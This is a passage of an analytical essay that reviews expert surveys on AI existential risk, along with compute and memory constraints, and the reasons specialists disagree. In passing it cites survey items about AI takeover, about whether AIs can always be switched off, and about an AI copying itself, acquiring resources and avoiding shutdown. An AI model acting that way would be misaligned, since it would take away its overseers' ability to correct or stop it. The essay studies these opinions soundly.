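Epoch's general index of model ability gives some support to his rule about resources. The best model's score has risen in a straight line, by about 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while training computation has grown exponentially. As with chess ratings, though, a straight line on one scale can be a curve on another. Before reasoning models, the index had risen by only 6 points a year. Developers more than doubled that rate without replacing the transformer, by teaching models to work through a problem at length before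 answering. If one idea can change the rate that much, nobody can use the rule to predict when progress will stop.

### How much of the improvement came from chips

It is easier to explain why AI became cheaper than why it became more capable. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games had fallen about 13-fold a year. A reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025 could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

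If chips became 1.49 times better per dollar each year, the remaining factor is

13 / 1.49 ≈ 8.7 times a year.

This calculation may understate how much chips contributed, because they also got better at moving data. Including the extra factor of 1.8 in Epoch's index reduces the remainder to about five.

Business rather than technology explains some of that remainder. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a new level of ability falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year after two years. They suggest that companies charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. One reader pointed out that AI companies can also sell below cost because investors cover their losses. In *The Price of Progress*, Thompson (2025) found a slower decline of 5 to 10 times a year and attributed it to market forces, better hardware and better algorithms. Better chips alone don't explain even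 a fivefold yearly decline.

Dettmers's own research shows how much software can improve a model's results without better chips. In a January 2026 essay, he described working with a small open model that could fix almost none of the real software bugs in a standard test. The model often got function names slightly wrong, so he wrote a program that matched each name to the nearest real one, which raised its success rate to 7%. Ensuring that its commands always ended with the required closing tag raised the rate to 14%, and similar repairs raised it to 24%, about the same as the much larger GPT-4o at the time.

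He didn't rule out this kind of progress entirely. He wrote that small companies might overtake the leading labs through better research, which would make expensive data centers a liability. But he also described efficient inference as a largely solved problem and expected new ideas about networks to bring only small gains. That is hard to reconcile with a cost that falls several times a year for reasons other than chips. He could reply that making existing abilities cheaper is just "filling gaps", but that doesn't account for the freelance projects, where the best model did work that no model could do a year earlier.

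Nobody has published a similar breakdown for that increase in ability. Developers used more chips, better chips and better training methods together. Dettmers had allowed for one or two more years of gains from using more chips, so the 2026 results refute his suggestion of a plateau but not his forecast that scaling will end by about 2027.

### Shortages of memory and electricity

Developers may run short of parts and power before chips stop improving. In December 2026 Nvidia said it was shipping more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, the fastest start of any of its products (박, 2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*). Each rack has 72 GPUs, and each GPU needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so these racks alone use about 576,000 stacks a month.

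This demand is already raising prices for other buyers. Android Authority reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026) that supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of the world's memory capacity. The market research firm IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 than in 2025, and shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14%.

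Electricity is a slower problem to fix. By January 2026, AI's power capacity was comparable to New York State's peak use, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. Most of that growth therefore came from using more electricity, and more efficient hardware contributed only a factor of about 1.3. A one-gigawatt data center takes about two years to build. Nvidia now offers racks in prefabricated containers, which it says can cut installation from six months to as little as 14 days, but only on a site that is ready for them.

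These limits may already be slowing the growth of the largest sites. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data center, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, slightly more than that of one human brain by Dettmers's 2015 estimate. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. If Hyperion is the largest site by then, the computing power of the largest site will have grown about 2.2-fold a year, much more slowly than the fivefold annual growth in training computation. Developers can make up some of the difference by training for longer or across several sites, but not indefinitely.

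A shortage is different from a physical limit because manufacturers can build more factories when prices are high. But factories take years to build, and until they open, expensive memory could cancel out the gains from better chip designs. Epoch's figures for performance per dollar end in 2025, before the worst of the shortage. If the figures for 2027 show a decline, Dettmers will have been right that memory would hold AI back, though the reason will have been a lack of factories and not just physics.

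## What surveys show about each profession

Several surveys have measured how likely AI experts think a catastrophe is, and some divide the answers by type of work. The clearest professional difference in these surveys is between AI safety researchers and everybody else in AI. Dettmers, an engineer, blamed the idea of runaway self-improvement partly on philosophers at Oxford, but if the disagreement about superintelligence were between those two professions, the surveys should show calm engineers and worried philosophers.

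### Four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran one of the first of these surveys at Oxford, while Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence*. Müller and Cannon later criticized the standard argument. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports 170 answers from about 550 people invited, a response rate of 31%.

The survey covered four groups. People who had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI were mostly theorists, and many doubted claims of easy progress. People at two Oxford conferences on AGI mostly did technical work and wanted to build general AI. The other two groups were members of a Greek association of published AI researchers and the hundred most cited living authors in AI.

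Müller and Bostrom asked respondents when a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They then asked, supposing such a machine existed, how likely superintelligence was within the next 30 years and how the machine would affect humanity in the long run.

| Group | Answers | Even chance of such a machine by | Superintelligence within 30 years | Good or extremely good outcome | Existential catastrophe |
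|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 41% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 53% | 24% |
| Greek AI researchers | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% | 61% | 6% |
| Most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 60% | 8% |

The dates and the figures for superintelligence are medians, and the last two columns are averages.

The philosophy group thought existential catastrophe was more than twice as likely as the most cited authors did, though both groups expected human-level AI at about the same time. Evidently, people can doubt that progress will be easy and still worry about where it leads.

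Müller and Bostrom describe the gap as one between "theoretical" and "technical" groups. They count the AGI conferences as theoretical, although by their own description most of the people there did technical work. Those attendees gave the highest probability of catastrophe in the survey, so even in 2012, working on the technology did not reliably make people calm about it.

Differences in how the groups were reached may explain part of the gap. Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted the conferences that the first two groups attended, and one of those conferences was about the risks of AGI. A far larger share of those two groups also replied. The Greek group was so small that one person changing an answer from 0% to 100% would have raised its average by almost four percentage points.

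Only 20 of the 170 respondents gave philosophy as their main discipline, compared with 107 for computer science, and the paper doesn't report the philosophers' answers separately.

Hubert Dreyfus, who had spoken at the 2011 conference, refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". His refusal points to a problem, because someone who considers human-level AI a confused idea has little reason to fill in a form about when it will arrive. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that the majority who had not replied expected human-level AI later than those who had, but three answers are too few to be sure.

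Only two of those who replied said there would never be even a 10% chance of human-level AI. Yet at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 50 of 123 people had said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. The two surveys differed in both their audiences and their questions. A machine could do most jobs without having every aspect of a human mind, so a follower of Searle could consistently answer "never" at Dartmouth and "2050" to Müller and Bostrom.

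Computer scientists already disagreed about the danger in 1972. Müller and Bostrom also describe a poll from that year of 67 British and American computer scientists. About half of those who answered a question on machines taking over human affairs called the risk "negligible", and most of the others called it "substantial".

### Published AI researchers in 2023

The largest survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, avoids the problem of polling people at one's own conferences. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to people who had published the previous year at any of six leading AI venues. They reached about 18,500 working addresses, offered $50 for participation, and got 2,778 responses, or 15%. They described the subject in the invitation only as the future of AI progress, so that it would not especially attract people with strong views about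 danger.

Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about disaster. In the broadest version, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. If nine people say 5% and one says 90%, the median is 5% but the mean is 13.5%.

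On this version, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. A second version covered only disasters caused by people's inability to control AI. That is a narrower event, so its probability can't be higher, yet 51% of its respondents gave at least 10%. The difference is small enough to be chance, since different people answered each version, but it suggests respondents did not have a precise figure in mind. When the question had a 100-year limit, the share was 41%.

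Researchers in universities and in industry both gave a median of 5%. This is the best available evidence on whether working for a company makes AI researchers less worried, and it shows no difference. Industry researchers were less willing to take part (their share of respondents was 61% of their share of non-respondents), but this probably didn't shift the overall median much, because the two groups' medians were the same.

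People who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. The size of this difference is uncertain because two of the paper's tables are hard to reconcile. In one, 71% of the people who had thought most about the social impact of such machines gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%. The other gives a median of 5% for people who had "thought more". Grace and colleagues also warn that people may think about the subject because they are already worried.

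The same researchers were quite skeptical about parts of the argument and about other people's fears. Of eleven traits that some advanced AI systems might have by 2043, taking actions to gain power was the only one they gave a median probability below 50%. A majority, 55%, thought people's concerns about AI risk came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. But the median respondent gave about even odds that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct, and 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. Many AI researchers evidently think the public is worried for the wrong reasons but that some worry is justified.

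There are still reasons to doubt their forecasts. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics, but by late 2026 AI had solved several such problems. Their answers also depended heavily on how the question was worded. They gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but an even chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

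Grace and colleagues also collected smaller surveys, where the wording matters just as much. In 2022, 36% of 327 researchers in computational linguistics agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In 2023, 72% of 216 computer science professors said they were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI will end up. A person can be optimistic overall and still consider a catastrophe plausible.

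### Specialists and trained forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Unlike respondents to an ordinary survey, its 169 participants had four months to argue with one another. About half were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, and the rest were specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

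Grace and colleagues give the median probabilities that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Median | 95% interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. Knowledge of AI can't fully explain this gap, because specialists in nuclear weapons and disease gave a figure about five times as high as the superforecasters did. The AI experts' interval is also wide enough to overlap with the superforecasters'.

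Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that arguing did not materially change either side's views. A smaller project then brought together 22 people who disagreed especially strongly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the worried participants, all of them specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The organizers picked these people for their disagreement, so the figures show how far apart informed people can be but don't indicate what a typical specialist or forecaster believes.

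The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the specialists and the superforecasters had done about equally well overall on the 38 short-term questions with answers by mid-2025. Skeptics might reasonably have preferred the superforecasters' lower figure because of their record of accurate predictions, but this result removes that reason. It doesn't give a reason to prefer the specialists' higher figure either, since skill at predicting the next three years may not extend to 2100.

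Very small probabilities are also hard to elicit. Grace and colleagues cite a finding from the tournament's organizers that estimates of existential risk from AI by members of the public differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on the question's format. Respondents gave much lower numbers if they first saw examples of the odds of unlikely events.

### The expert panels of 2025 and 2026

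The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel every month. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025), set out to map the views of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public, because few people had done so systematically. The 277 experts who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The panel's "expert" median therefore reflects the views of many people who have never built an AI system.

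The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median probabilities that experts assigned, in May and June 2026, to a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. It gives these probabilities for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work.

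| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Much of the disagreement about danger may be about how fast AI will progress, since the median expert's own estimate for the century rises fivefold with faster progress. The figures aren't comparable with those of Grace and colleagues, because a disaster that killed a billion people would count here without being extinction, and a takeover of the kind Christiano fears would not count if most people survived it. The published summary gives a single median for all the experts, so it doesn't show whether those from industry were less worried than the economists.

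The superforecasters were more worried than the experts about disasters smaller than extinction. They put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 70%, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. Their low estimates of extinction in 2022 evidently did not come from a general belief that AI is safe.

The superforecasters have also moved closer to the experts on how important AI will be. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade and 8 the technology of a century. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap in nine months. Four months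 of argument in 2022 had barely changed either group's views on extinction, so watching AI progress may persuade forecasters more than arguing with specialists does, though the extinction question was a different one.

In spring 2026, the panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this agreement by 2050 if it happens at all. This is a forecast of other panelists' opinions as well as of technology. The institute had earlier revised its launch report and the accompanying post, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers found an error in how it had presented another question of this type.

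A separate study asked 272 experts from 37 countries for their judgments over three rounds in late 2025 (MIT Sloan, 2026). The experts, who worked in industry, universities, government and civil society, placed dangerous AI capabilities among the five most severe harms likely in the next five years. But the study counted a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, so its probabilities don't measure the risk that people lose control of the world.

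### Safety researchers, academics and industry staff

Most of these surveys measure how likely people think a disaster is. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, instead asked which of the skeptics' arguments people accept. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading AI conference, and 111 (about 10%) answered. About two-thirds of those who answered were academics.

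Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), so 3 is neutral. Four of the statements correspond closely to objections that engineers and philosophers have made:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
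| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

Industry staff were the most inclined to call the risks overstated and to expect AI without goals. But they had no more confidence in an off switch than academics did, and both groups leaned slightly towards disagreeing that it would always work. This is evidence against the idea that engineers are calm because they know how to shut machines down.

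The differences between academics and industry staff may well be chance. If two random samples of sizes a and b come from groups with the same views, their averages will typically differ by about

s × √(1/a + 1/b),

where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. Field's table omits the group sizes, but they can be worked out from the averages. Every average for safety researchers is a whole number of sevenths (1.57 is 11/7 and 1.29 is 9/7), which suggests that seven people answered. The other columns fit 14 industry staff and 55 academics.

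On the off switch, s is 1.32, so chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.40 between academics and industry staff, and the actual difference is only 0.22. Between safety researchers and academics, chance would typically produce a difference of 0.53, and the actual difference is 1.64, about three times as large. The gap over whether the risks are overstated is also well beyond chance, and the gap over existing methods probably is too, but the gap over whether AI will have goals is not.

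This calculation assumes random samples, and Field's weren't random. Most of the safety researchers came through the Cambridge fellowship that also supported the survey, and people who join a fellowship on AI safety are presumably worried before they apply. The paper's percentages imply about ten safety researchers rather than seven, but either number is too few to represent a profession.

The paper is also inconsistent about how many experts know the basic ideas. Its abstract says that only 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. A table shows that 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The other 37% must have known at least a little about it, so the abstract makes the experts seem more ignorant than they were.

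Field found that people who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak, at −0.23. Familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers (the square of −0.23). Explaining the correlation would require looking at how people acquire their expertise.

Respondents agreed more than the table suggests. Of all respondents, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Of the three groups, industry staff rejected the statement about safety work most firmly, with an average of 1.86, even though they were the most likely to call the risks overstated.

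Academics and industry staff mostly doubted that existing methods could produce AGI, which the survey defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. They answered before AI's mathematical results of 2026 and might answer differently now.

### An audience that chose to attend

Field also had respondents read a short text, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article. Their opinions barely changed, whichever text they read. A public event at Harvard in March 2026 had more effect on its audience, whose views were already very different from those of AI researchers.

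*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of about 180 attendees gave before and after the event. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk based on the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard.

Before Soares spoke, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe loss of power was about 50%, ten times the AI researchers' 5%. The wording accounts for some of the difference, because respondents to the Harvard version had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference. They also picked from ranges instead of filling in a blank. But the audience was not a random sample, because its members had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone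 Dies*.

A second question allows a cleaner comparison because several polls used the same wording. It asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024, while 93% of the audience at the Harvard event agreed before the talk. AI improved a great deal between the polls, but a gap of more than 50 points at the same university suggests that any survey may be skewed if interested people are more likely to reply.

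The median estimate rose to about 70% after the event. Of the 15 people who said they had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares rightly treat the experts' result as weak evidence and acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Academics and non-academics in the audience did not differ significantly on any measure, so profession again made less difference than the decision to attend.

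None of these surveys sampled ordinary software engineers, such as web developers or server administrators. Grace and colleagues' industry group consists of people who publish AI research, and Field required graduate training or work experience in machine learning. Cegłowski and Cantrill, who made some of the best-known engineering objections, come from parts of the software industry that neither survey tried to cover. None of the surveys sampled philosophers of AI separately either. The closest sample is the group of 43 from the 2011 conference, who answered a decade before ChatGPT and before most of the philosophical papers on power-seeking.

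## Why expertise leads to different conclusions

Surveys show that people who work on AI safety are far more worried than other AI researchers, but they don't show why. People in the debate have offered at least five explanations, most of them unflattering to somebody:

- Skeptics have not met the arguments.
- People choose jobs that suit what they already believe.
- People at the leading labs see new capabilities before anyone else.
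- Money and reputation distort people's judgment.
- Each trade trains its members to look at a different part of the problem.

### Do skeptics know the arguments?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, attributes skepticism about AI risk partly to ignorance. In a 2021 paper on the causes of this skepticism, he complained that many commentators seem unaware of the literature on AI risk. He thought an intelligent person would find it difficult to study the best of that literature and stay unconvinced, and he proposed education as the main remedy.

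Drawing on a 2025 survey, Field suggests that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of everyone else.

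The correlation can't establish that. Someone who starts to worry about AI will probably read about it and pick up the vocabulary, so the worry may come before the knowledge. The mix of respondents matters too. About 9% of them were safety researchers. If a group makes up a share p of a sample and differs from everyone else by d₁ standard deviations in knowledge and d₂ in belief, it adds

p(1 − p) × d₁ × d₂

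to the correlation, even if learning the terms never changed anybody's mind. The safety researchers' average on whether the risks are overstated was about 1.5 standard deviations below everyone else's. If their knowledge was 1.5 standard deviations above, which is a guess, they alone would contribute 0.09 × 0.91 × 1.5 × (−1.5) ≈ −0.18, most of the correlation Field found.

A better test is to teach skeptics the arguments and see whether they change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with 11 skeptics and 11 proponents who disagreed especially strongly. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes both groups. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were specialists, and all 11 had previously put the chance of extinction from AI this century below 1%. The proponents were safety researchers and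 generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the proponents.

Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median proponent spent 31. The skeptics had a series of essays to read on the case for concern, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarize the other's view. In a final survey, each group's list of the other side's best arguments closely matched the list that side gave for itself.

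The median answers barely moved:

| Question | Skeptics | Proponents |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before the project | 0.1% | 25% |
| The same question, after the project | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI beats people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
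| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Six proponents lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public were reacting to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4.

Ignorance therefore can't explain the doubts of these skeptics, or of philosophers such as Thorstad and Gallow, who know the literature in detail. It may well explain why people who have never looked into the subject doubt the risk.

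Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with an intellectual opponent whether either of them had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that the paper classed as "complicated". Some of those scholars had run new studies with their opponents, while Rosenberg's participants mostly had only one another's arguments to consider.

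### What eight weeks of argument left unresolved

Both groups expected AI to outdo people at most mental work this century. The skeptics thought many important tasks would still need people, physical skills would lag behind mental ones, and society might choose not to use powerful AI widely. Most of them therefore claimed that the danger is distant or that AI would be weak, and few thought superintelligence impossible. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

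Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive would not count, so the gap between the 0.12% and 20% estimates doesn't measure disagreement about losing control of AI.

Differences in values seem to explain little of the disagreement. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the disagreements in AI debates on Lex Fridman's podcast into definitions, facts, causes and morals. It notes that the two sides remain divided even though both want AI to benefit humanity. Rosenberg's skeptics shared that goal, judging by one's remark that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

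The organizers had hoped to find events before 2030 that would bring the two groups' forecasts closer together. The best of about 250 ideas was a finding by METR, or a similar group, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance and the median proponent 25%. Learning whether it had happened would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical proponent, mostly because proponents would lower their risk estimates slightly if it had not.

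Arithmetic is partly to blame. Suppose someone who now says 0.1% also thinks there is a 20% chance of seeing evidence that would raise her estimate to 1%. That possibility alone contributes

0.2 × 1% = 0.2%

to her present estimate, twice the figure she gave. A consistent person with a very low estimate must therefore expect that very little will alarm her. She can still be surprised, of course.

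Another question was about AI solving new problems in mathematics. According to the participants' own forecasts, learning the answer would leave a typical pair of them slightly further apart. That may be why AI's impressive results in 2026 have changed so few people's views about danger.

A proponent in the project noticed that the two sides were multiplying the probabilities of different events. Skeptics listed everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while proponents listed everything that must go right for it to survive. With five steps at 50% each, the skeptics' method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the proponents' method gives 97%. Each method is sound only if every item on its list is necessary. If there are several ways for either outcome to happen, that outcome is more likely than a single list suggests.

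### Frontier labs and universities

The most detailed evidence on how a workplace shapes opinion comes from Field, Douglas and Krueger's *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, nine were at universities, and five worked at nonprofits or other companies.

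Researchers at frontier labs mostly saw steady improvement of existing methods as a clear path to AI that automates AI research. Academics more often expected major obstacles. One PhD student doubted that language models could come up with an idea that changes a whole field, partly because nobody can recognize such an idea in advance.

In 16 of the 25 interviews, people doubted explosive growth on technical grounds. Eleven named computing power as a limit and five named data. Yet 20 of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. At least 11 people must therefore have doubted explosive growth and still considered this automation a major risk.

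The interviewees' views did not divide neatly between labs and universities. Only nine interviewees were academics, so at least seven of the 16 doubters worked outside academia, and one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

The study can't show how common any of these views is. Ten of the 25 interviewees came through personal contacts and recommendations, partly from a training program for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. Others came from conference workshops on subjects such as self-improving models, so the sample probably included few people who find the whole topic silly. Field alone sorted the interviews into themes, and the AI model Claude classified people's positions for the charts.

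Grace and colleagues had found that university and industry researchers gave the same median chance of disaster. The two findings are compatible, because most AI companies aren't frontier labs, and a researcher can doubt an intelligence explosion without doubting a disaster.

### Choosing a lab, or learning from it

Some lab researchers told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for frontier labs. That alone could produce a large gap. Suppose 20% of new PhDs expect explosive growth and are five times as likely as their classmates to join a lab. Believers would then make up

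(0.2 × 5) / (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 56%

of the lab's recruits, although nobody had changed their mind. Safety research probably attracts worried people in the same way.

But people inside the labs also see evidence that others don't. A former lab researcher cited "first-person experience of how fast things have gone", and recalled objections that later proved false. Half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question expected labs to keep their best research models to themselves. If labs do this, academics will be judging AI by older models.

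Working closely with AI can also mislead people. Someone who has seen every recent forecast of failure prove wrong may dismiss the next one, even if it is right. Events since the interviews have favored the labs on some points and the academics on others. A professor had said that a model able to write 10,000 correct lines of code would be a milestone, and within a year agents were rewriting programs many times that size. But in Epoch AI's test, models still failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, which is the kind of difficulty the PhD student had in mind.

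The four people who had left frontier labs had mixed views about the path ahead. They had seen the technology up close and no longer worked there, but four people are far too few to draw conclusions from, and some may have left because they disagreed with their employers. A lab could easily test whether selection or seeing the models explains the gap between its employees and academics by asking new employees for their forecasts on their first day and again a year later. If selection explains it, new employees will already hold the views common at the lab when they arrive. If seeing the models explains it, their opinions will change during the year, and academics' opinions should follow once the same models reach the public.

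### Money and ridicule

Yampolskiy compares AI companies to tobacco companies, which spent years assuring the public that cigarettes were safe. He argues that people whose salaries and stock options depend on AI will find it hard to accept that it might be dangerous.

The interviews don't fit well with the reasonable suspicion that experts play down the risk because they have money at stake. Every interviewee at a frontier lab reported regular discussions of AI improving itself, and one was impressed by how openly leaders raised concerns. The people who expressed little concern were largely academics, who had less money at stake. Skeptics can reply that a lab that must impress investors benefits from exaggerating how powerful its product will become. A startup founder in the study thought labs need to raise another $20 billion every year.

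If money can explain both why people deny the danger and why they proclaim it, it explains neither unless someone predicts in advance which view it will encourage. Two details in the study help a little. The interviews were anonymous, so employees had little to gain by impressing investors, though they may have persuaded themselves. And a professor from China said that companies there "just want to use AI to make some money" and that people there mostly reject talk of an intelligence explosion. If so, the profit motive alone doesn't produce belief in one.

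Reputation works differently in universities. One PhD student said that an academic who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor described skepticism as part of academic culture, where people see a lack of criticism as a lack of knowledge. A lab researcher, speaking as an outsider, thought academics also feared for their funding.

Many academics sounded no more worried when they were anonymous, which suggests that ridicule does more than keep them quiet. It may discourage people from thinking about a subject at all, and several academics said they had given this one little thought. Safety researchers have the opposite incentive, since their grants and standing depend on the danger being real.

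### What engineers and philosophers check

Field's survey paper uses a distinction, drawn by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, between an engineering approach and a philosophical approach. The engineering approach is to start from present systems and consider which of their problems will get worse. The philosophical approach is to start from the limit of very advanced systems and to accept thought experiments that would be implausible for anything that exists now.

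In many disputes about superintelligence, engineers tend to look for a part that will break or use too many resources. Cantrill thought about a voltage regulator that never sent its message, and Dettmers about the resources needed to move data across a chip. Philosophers tend to look for a step in the argument that doesn't follow. Müller and Cannon asked whether "intelligence" means the same thing in each premise, and Gallow asked what follows if a machine's desires are random.

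These habits affect which premise a person examines, but they don't determine what the person concludes. Gallow and Thorstad used philosophers' methods and doubted the risk. An engineer's familiarity with failure can also support either side. Cantrill concluded from hardware problems that were hard to fix that a machine's plans would go wrong. Yampolskiy points to the poor security of ordinary software, which companies sell under contracts that deny all responsibility, and concludes that people will fail to make AI safe. Both are right about the failures they describe, so the dispute is about whether such failures will do more to disrupt a machine's plans or people's efforts to make AI safe.

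Some people who aren't engineers also distrust long theoretical arguments. Most of Rosenberg's skeptics were general forecasters, and they gave little weight to untested reasoning. They said a real demonstration of dangerous behavior would persuade them more.

### Two specialists in the same chips

Dettmers and Fu are a useful check on all five explanations because they share a specialty but disagreed in public. Dettmers wrote that AGI will not happen, and Fu wrote that it can. Both work on making AI run efficiently on existing chips, so neither can be ignorant of the hardware. They also chose similar work, use AI agents, and have the habits of the same trade. None of these things can explain their disagreement.

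Money might help explain why Fu and Dettmers reach different conclusions. Fu works for a company that sells computing power, so he gains if demand keeps growing. Dettmers's methods for running AI on cheaper hardware would matter more if giant data centers stopped paying off. But his methods are also valuable if models keep growing and memory stays scarce, so the same motive could have led him to the opposite conclusion.

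A simpler explanation is that Dettmers and Fu asked different questions, so both can be right. Dettmers asked how few large improvements to chips remain, and Fu asked how much of each chip's capacity developers leave unused.

One pair of researchers can't rule out a tendency among thousands, and Fu was arguing that AGI is possible, not that it is dangerous. But anyone who attributes a specialist's view to profession, employer or ignorance should first check whether a colleague with the same background disagrees.

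### Who is an expert on something that doesn't exist?

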